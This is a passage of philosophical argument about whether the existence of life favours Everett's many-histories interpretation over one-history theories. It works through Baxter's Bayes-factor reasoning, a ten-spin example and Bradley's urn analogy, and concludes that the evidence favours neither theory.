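In a 2026 argument for many histories, Baxter takes the evidence to be that "a life-bearing evidential situation is actual". If a single history has a one-in-a-million probability of containing life, that is the likelihood of the evidence on a one-history theory. On Everett's theory, life certainly exists in some branch, as long as its amplitude isn't zero, so the evidence favours Everett's theory by a million to one. This factor is much smaller if life is common. If the expected number of independent origins of life in a single history were three, the probability of at least one would be 0.95, and the Bayes factor would be only 1.05.

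Baxter agrees that a low-weight branch shouldn't give a theory strong support merely by existing, since evidence would then be too easy to find. But Baxter replies that observers should use branch weights to work out what to expect, whereas this argument is about why there is any life at all. Baxter also doesn't ask why our exact history happened, since every exact history is improbable, just as every order of a shuffled pack is.

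Suppose, though, that life required ten quantum events, each with a probability of one half. A one-history theory would give life a probability of 1/1,024, while on Everett's theory life would certainly exist somewhere. The existence of life would favour Everett's theory by 1,024 to 1, the same factor that naive conditionalisation produced from ten spins. Choosing a broad class of histories doesn't avoid the problem, because "at least nine of the ten spins are up" is also a broad class, and it certainly occurs in some branch.

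A physicist could have seen any of the other sequences of spins, but nobody could have seen a lifeless history. This difference might matter, because in Bradley's urn example a small ball is evidence for tails if the hole lets out only small balls. But with that hole, the urn could also have produced no ball, and anyone watching would then have known that the coin had landed heads. Nobody can watch a universe from outside to see whether it produces life.

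If we use branch weights for life as we do for spins, a history with life has the same small probability under both theories, so the existence of life favours neither. If we take the existence of observers for granted, both theories make it certain that we find life, so again neither gains. Baxter's argument succeeds only if the existence of life somewhere counts as evidence in its own right. The probabilities of "life exists somewhere" and "life exists nowhere" sum to one, but every possible observation falls under the first, so none could count against many histories in this test.
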